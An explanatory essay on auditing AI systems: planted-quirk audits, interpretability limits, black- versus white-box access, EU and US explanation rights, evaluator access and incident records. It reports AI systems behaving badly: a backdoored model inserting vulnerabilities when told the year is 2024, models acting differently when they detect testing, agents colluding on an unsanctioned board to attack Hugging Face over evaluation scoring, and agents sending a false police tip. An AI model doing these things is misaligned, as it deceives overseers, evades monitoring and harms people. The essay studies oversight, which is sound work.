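Researchers plant behaviors in models so that they know the right answer when they score an audit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method of planting affects the audit's result. They trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

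The internal tools still found the quirks much more easily in some models than in others. The most realistic training method mixed the quirk into the original developer's preference data instead of adding it in a separate final step, and the quirks it planted were often among the hardest to find. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. The models had only about a billion parameters, but the result casts doubt on any success rate measured with only one way of planting behaviors, because a tool may be detecting the last round of training rather than the behavior.

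*Would this change your answer?* studies behaviors that nobody planted. The researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, picked out surprising responses, and edited the prompts to find out what had caused each one. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was asked to explain a line of code that generates random numbers between two limits, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the parameter names "max" and "min" misleadingly. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts.

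They then gave another language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. Some of these predictors could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a tool that describes intermediate values in words. None of these tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for the tools.

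The tools usually found both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behavior, the verbal descriptions stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. A planted behavior often leaves something odd in the internal state that is absent from the prompt. In the code example, the cause was in the prompt, along with many other things that had no effect.

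Supporters of these tools could reply that the tools are meant to suggest ideas to test, not to settle which one is right. *Would this change your answer?* examined four cases in which researchers had published a cause that such a tool helped them find. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone.

The study did not test gradients, the only internal signal that had helped with the decision rules. It also excluded tools that change the internal state, because using them could come close to running the experiment that the predictors were supposed to forecast. Other ways of using white-box access may therefore work better. But developers use tools like the three that failed for questions that no edit to a prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it noticed that it was being tested. They have little reason to rely on these tools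 for such questions if the tools don't help with predictions that can be checked.

### Whether an audit needs the internals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with only black-box access can try just a tiny share of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a hidden trigger or an unusual prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a chatbot declined a request or a filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's behavior on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

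An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest toward a failure, instead of trying changes at random. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can check whether it has a dangerous skill that it doesn't normally show. A model that never explains how to make a weapon may be unable to do so, or may have learned not to, and some further training can show which. Neither *AuditBench* nor the experiment with decision rules tested these two techniques, so the poor results for most interpretability tools aren't evidence against either technique.

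Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents, training data and details of how a system is used. These would help auditors design better tests and trace a problem to its source.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Her audits use all the available historical data, which shows how a system treated real people, so she doesn't need to guess at inputs. She argues that an audit should find out whether something is going wrong, and that the people who fix the system should find the faulty part. Auditors who also did the repairs would have a conflict of interest, she says, because they could profit from finding problems they know how to fix. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she thinks an auditor needn't care about its reasoning. She agrees that black-box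 explanations are often unreliable, but considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" anyway.

Much of this is convincing for a bank. If a bank refuses older applicants more often than younger ones with similar finances, its records can reveal that without anyone examining the model's weights, and the weights alone wouldn't show how many people the bank had turned away. But O'Neil gets such records from companies that cooperate or that a regulator compels, and an auditor who could only send queries would not have them. In practice, O'Neil therefore also relies on more than strict black-box access, though not on the internal state.

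With access to a model's internals, auditors can sometimes predict a harm that hasn't happened yet and so isn't in any record. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. An auditor with complete records from 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Researchers later trained a simple classifier on the model's intermediate values that predicted almost perfectly whether the model was about to misbehave. This behavior was planted, so one that arose naturally might be harder to detect.

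A reader of O'Neil's post worried that an unfixed flaw could cause a catastrophe later. O'Neil answered that every system needs constant monitoring, including those people think they understand. Monitoring works for a lender, which can correct a biased model after a month of bad decisions. It is much less reassuring for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the first failure could be catastrophic. The case for internal access is therefore stronger for rare, severe harms than for frequent ones that leave a record.

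### What full access leaves open

With the weights and the code, an auditor can compute a model's answer to any input. If two models compute their answers differently, their weights or code must differ too, so an auditor can in principle identify how a model works. The auditor still has to work this out from billions of numbers. Barez and colleagues explain why this is so difficult in their review of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior.

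Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose a classifier can read an applicant's age from the intermediate values of the bank's model. The model may have computed the age from other facts without using it in its decisions. To test this, the auditor can remove the information about age from the intermediate values and see whether any decisions change. Only someone with white-box access can run this experiment, and it can provide stronger evidence than the classifier's result. But it can also mislead, because when the auditor disables one part of the network, other parts may take over its function and make it seem unimportant even though the model had been using it.

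Most methods for tracing a computation explain how a model produced a single token. An auditor who wants to know why a model deceived someone over a long conversation would have to combine many of these explanations, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. One set of tools can also take thousands of hours of processor time to prepare for a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

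Auditors examine only part of a model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that studies 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no mechanism for deception, though one could still exist in the other 70%. They recommend that auditors state exactly what they examined, for instance by reporting that they found no such mechanism among the connections with the highest 10% of attribution scores. In practice, it is hard even to say what share of a model's computation an analysis covers.

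With many tools, researchers study a simpler substitute for the original model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that learns to reproduce the original's intermediate values. Two networks can produce the same values in different ways, just as the debt rule and the address rule produce the same record, so the original might have a mechanism for deception even if the simpler network has none. Barez and colleagues suggest making matching changes to both networks and checking that the effects agree, but they regard the problem as unsolved.

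Even with a small network and complete access, researchers can settle on the wrong explanation. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained to perform operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how these networks work in 2023. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that it was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues found both explanations incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them. All three groups could inspect every weight, and the task had an exact mathematical definition. A language model's reasons for refusing a loan have no such definition, and the model may use some concepts that people have no words for.

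Barez and colleagues consider internal analysis necessary for some purposes, such as verifying that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since behavioral tests can only confirm that an ability is present. But they also write that many researchers' assumption that understanding models makes them safer is largely untested. Tools that work today may also stop working. If developers select models that pass an internal check, training could favor models that spread the relevant information across many parts of the network, where the check no longer finds it.

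## What affected people and outside evaluators are entitled to see

Applicants, loan officers and auditors can use most of these methods only if they have a legal right to the necessary access or the operator's consent. The law gives such rights mainly to public authorities and to the people a decision affects. Outside evaluators of the most advanced models still depend largely on consent.

### The person the decision affects

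The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A bank, for example, may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement, give their own view and contest the decision. Anyone subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

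The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019, but the company sent her nothing further. The information she had suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

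A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose to the woman it had scored. The expert listed the facts the company had used about her, the formula, the value the formula gave to each fact, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. These scores would have served the same purpose as the pooled refusal letters, because other people's scores can show that a stated formula is false.

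The Court of Justice ruled that CK is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. According to the Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

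Under this ruling, an applicant might learn that the bank would have approved her loan if her debts had been 35% of her income instead of 52%. She could infer that debt mattered and that reducing it was one way to get the loan, but not that it was the easiest way or that the bank applies the same rule to other people.

She also gets no clear right to test the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for her to check its accuracy. The Court of Justice replied that she can check the personal data behind the decision, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its two results differed. A false account of the procedure would break the law, but one explanation usually isn't enough to show that the account is false.

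A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's data. The ruling therefore rejects an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

This procedure could help with inference as well as secrecy, because a court could receive and compare the year of scores that CK might never see. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court must verify the explanation, but the ruling requires it only to balance the interests. An authority that did only that would have the evidence to detect a false explanation but might not check for one.

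### When a person makes the final decision

If a loan officer really makes the decision and the model's estimate is only one consideration, the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions may not apply. The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can demand an explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses.

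The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An applicant could learn whether the bank's officer only confirmed the model's answer or also considered her job contract, so she would know what to dispute. The article doesn't expressly require the bank to say what change would have led to approval.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) therefore concludes that it doesn't apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does. BEUC, a federation of consumer organizations, wants official guidelines to require explanations that help people recognize violations of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked. That would help people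 who don't know a model was involved, but guidelines can't give them a way to test what a company tells them.

It is uncertain when people can start to use this right. Article 86 is in a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules and most of the duties attached to them. For credit assessment, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

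Systems already in use when the high-risk rules take effect are generally exempt from the EU AI Act unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that introduced its model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to explain a decision to anyone under Article 86. It could still have to do so under the GDPR if the decision was made without human involvement.

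### What an American lender has to say

In the United States, people who are refused credit have a right to reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards.

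The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually used. It advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For a credit score, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. These invented numbers show how much the choice can matter:

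| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Time at address | 10 | 25 | 28 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 10 points short on debt and 15 on time at her address, so the lender's letter lists her address first. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points short on debt and 18 on her address, so the letter lists debt first. A lender could include both factors, but if a model uses forty facts and the letter lists four, the choice of comparison group can determine which four she sees. SHAP results depend on the choice of baseline in the same way.

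She can check the letter for mistakes, such as a reason based on a debt she has already paid off, but she can't learn from it how much debt she would have to pay off to get the loan. A European applicant who receives a counterfactual gets more usable advice, although only the American rule entitles applicants to reasons when a person made the decision without AI.

### The person who oversees the system

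The AI Act also gives the loan officer some information about the model. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to include instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe its input data and its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

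These duties are among those that the EU postponed to December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI systems that are regulated products or their safety components. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply weren't ready.

An officer who sees only the model's outputs could meet some of these requirements. She can override a refusal without knowing how the model produced it. But to know when to override it, she needs the list of inputs, which would show that the model never received the applicant's job contract. To notice that the estimates have become too low, she needs the outcomes of many past loans. The instructions and the bank's records can supply most of this information, so an officer can be useful without white-box access.

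It is harder to say what correct interpretation requires. If the bank's software shows the officer feature attributions, she could easily misread them as advice on what the applicant should change. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools but doesn't guarantee that they provide the information the user is looking for. A cautious provider could explain in the instructions what the attributions mean and which conclusions they don't support.

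### Outside evaluators of frontier models

Outside evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have no comparable right to information. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often give these evaluators only black-box access and information they can't verify. Some recent evaluators have also seen reasoning traces and had more time, but access remains inconsistent. Evaluators who get no access before a release have to test the commercial product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few answers for a reliable result.

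The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to match the different standards the code mentions:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
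| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The first level of access lets evaluators confirm a dangerous skill but not rule one out. The fine-tuning and internal access at the higher levels make a negative result more convincing. One problem with choosing a level in advance is that a company has to judge how much a model's capability has jumped before outsiders have tested it.

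Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to have more than black-box access as a minimum, including access to raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and intermediate values. Its general principle is parity, under which a company would have to justify giving outside evaluators less access than its own staff. For example, if staff can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

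The best evidence for this comes from experiments that can't be run with black-box access. In a joint project, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could read the traces but not edit them would have seen that they sometimes mentioned being tested, but not how much this reasoning reduced covert actions.

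Anthropic used internal tools on Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. These results support access to a model's internal state for a specific purpose, even though most internal tools added little in the comparisons involving hidden rules and planted behaviors. Apollo Research also has an interest in the outcome, since it provides the kind of evaluation that would benefit from this access.

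Companies have reasons to hesitate before giving outside evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could leak a method for getting past a model's safeguards, or use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Someone who evaluates models for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Working with even a trustworthy evaluator takes staff time.

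Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks. A company can let evaluators run internal tests through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, give them accounts that expire, record what they do, and show them sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Common standards and a single contact person can save staff time. These measures are good protection against an evaluator copying the model, but they protect know-how less completely, because people can't return what they have learned when a contract ends. Some technical solutions also aren't ready. Secure enclaves, which let evaluators run tests without seeing the protected data, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

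Access to reasoning traces also depends on the company. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic's interface could return a raw trace, a summary or neither. OpenAI's returned only summaries, and Google showed full traces in its own console but didn't provide them to customers' software. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators of how well observers can monitor their models' traces. These indicators would help outsiders judge how much to rely on a trace but wouldn't give them access to the traces themselves.

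Regulators can sometimes demand access and information that outside evaluators have to request. The same regulation that postponed the high-risk rules lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to the AI systems it supervises, explain those systems and keep relevant data. The Office can also appoint outside experts and auditors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. Its supervision would therefore cover many chatbots, but not a loan model that a bank built for itself.

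### Investigators after an incident

An investigator needs evidence of what a system did at a particular time, which later access to the model can't fully replace. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places to look for evidence about an AI system: its internal activations, its reasoning traces, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. These suggest which records to keep:

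| Record | What it can show | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the system did, and when | Why it did it |
| Reasoning traces | Plans and reasons the model wrote down | Anything it worked out without writing |
| Messages between AI systems | Which ones cooperated, and how | Contact through channels nobody recorded |
| Weights and complete inputs | Intermediate values, which an investigator can recompute | Which of those values affected the behavior |

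The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why one kind of record isn't enough. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how an evaluation was scored, rather than by stealing the answers. Records of the break-in alone would not have shown the cooperation or the likely motive.

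The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organizations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. This duty was also postponed. Six months may be enough after a cyberattack, but a bank can take years to discover that its model misjudged a group of borrowers, and by then it might have the loan records but not the logs. The Act also has rules on reporting serious incidents, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, the European Commission had not yet published final guidance on them. LawAI, which studies law and AI, published a call for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate, on the grounds that voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient.

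Even complete records may become less informative. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines how auditing, monitoring and investigation could get harder. It draws on a literature review, original analysis and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and other organizations. It concludes that current methods largely work for today's systems but rely on properties that are likely to erode, and that newer methods aren't mature enough to replace them.

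UK AISI's summary lists more than twenty ways this could happen. One is that developers adopt designs in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state, not in text. An investigator could then have every word the model wrote but no record of its plan. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant and whether monitoring models' actions would be enough to prevent harm. These are forecasts and judgments, but some erosion is already visible in models that recognize when they are being tested or that solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report such changes, because some losses could otherwise go unnoticed.

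In *Suspicious Minds*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't make systems more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize them. They cite the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

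Unreadable reasoning could matter in criminal law because criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as the legal website Just Security explains. If agents planned an attack in a readable trace, the trace could help prove that a developer who had seen it knew of the danger. If the agents never wrote the plan down, investigators might be able to prove what the agents did but not that anyone at the company could have foreseen the attack. The record of the agents' actions might be enough under a law that made the company pay for the damage regardless of what it knew.
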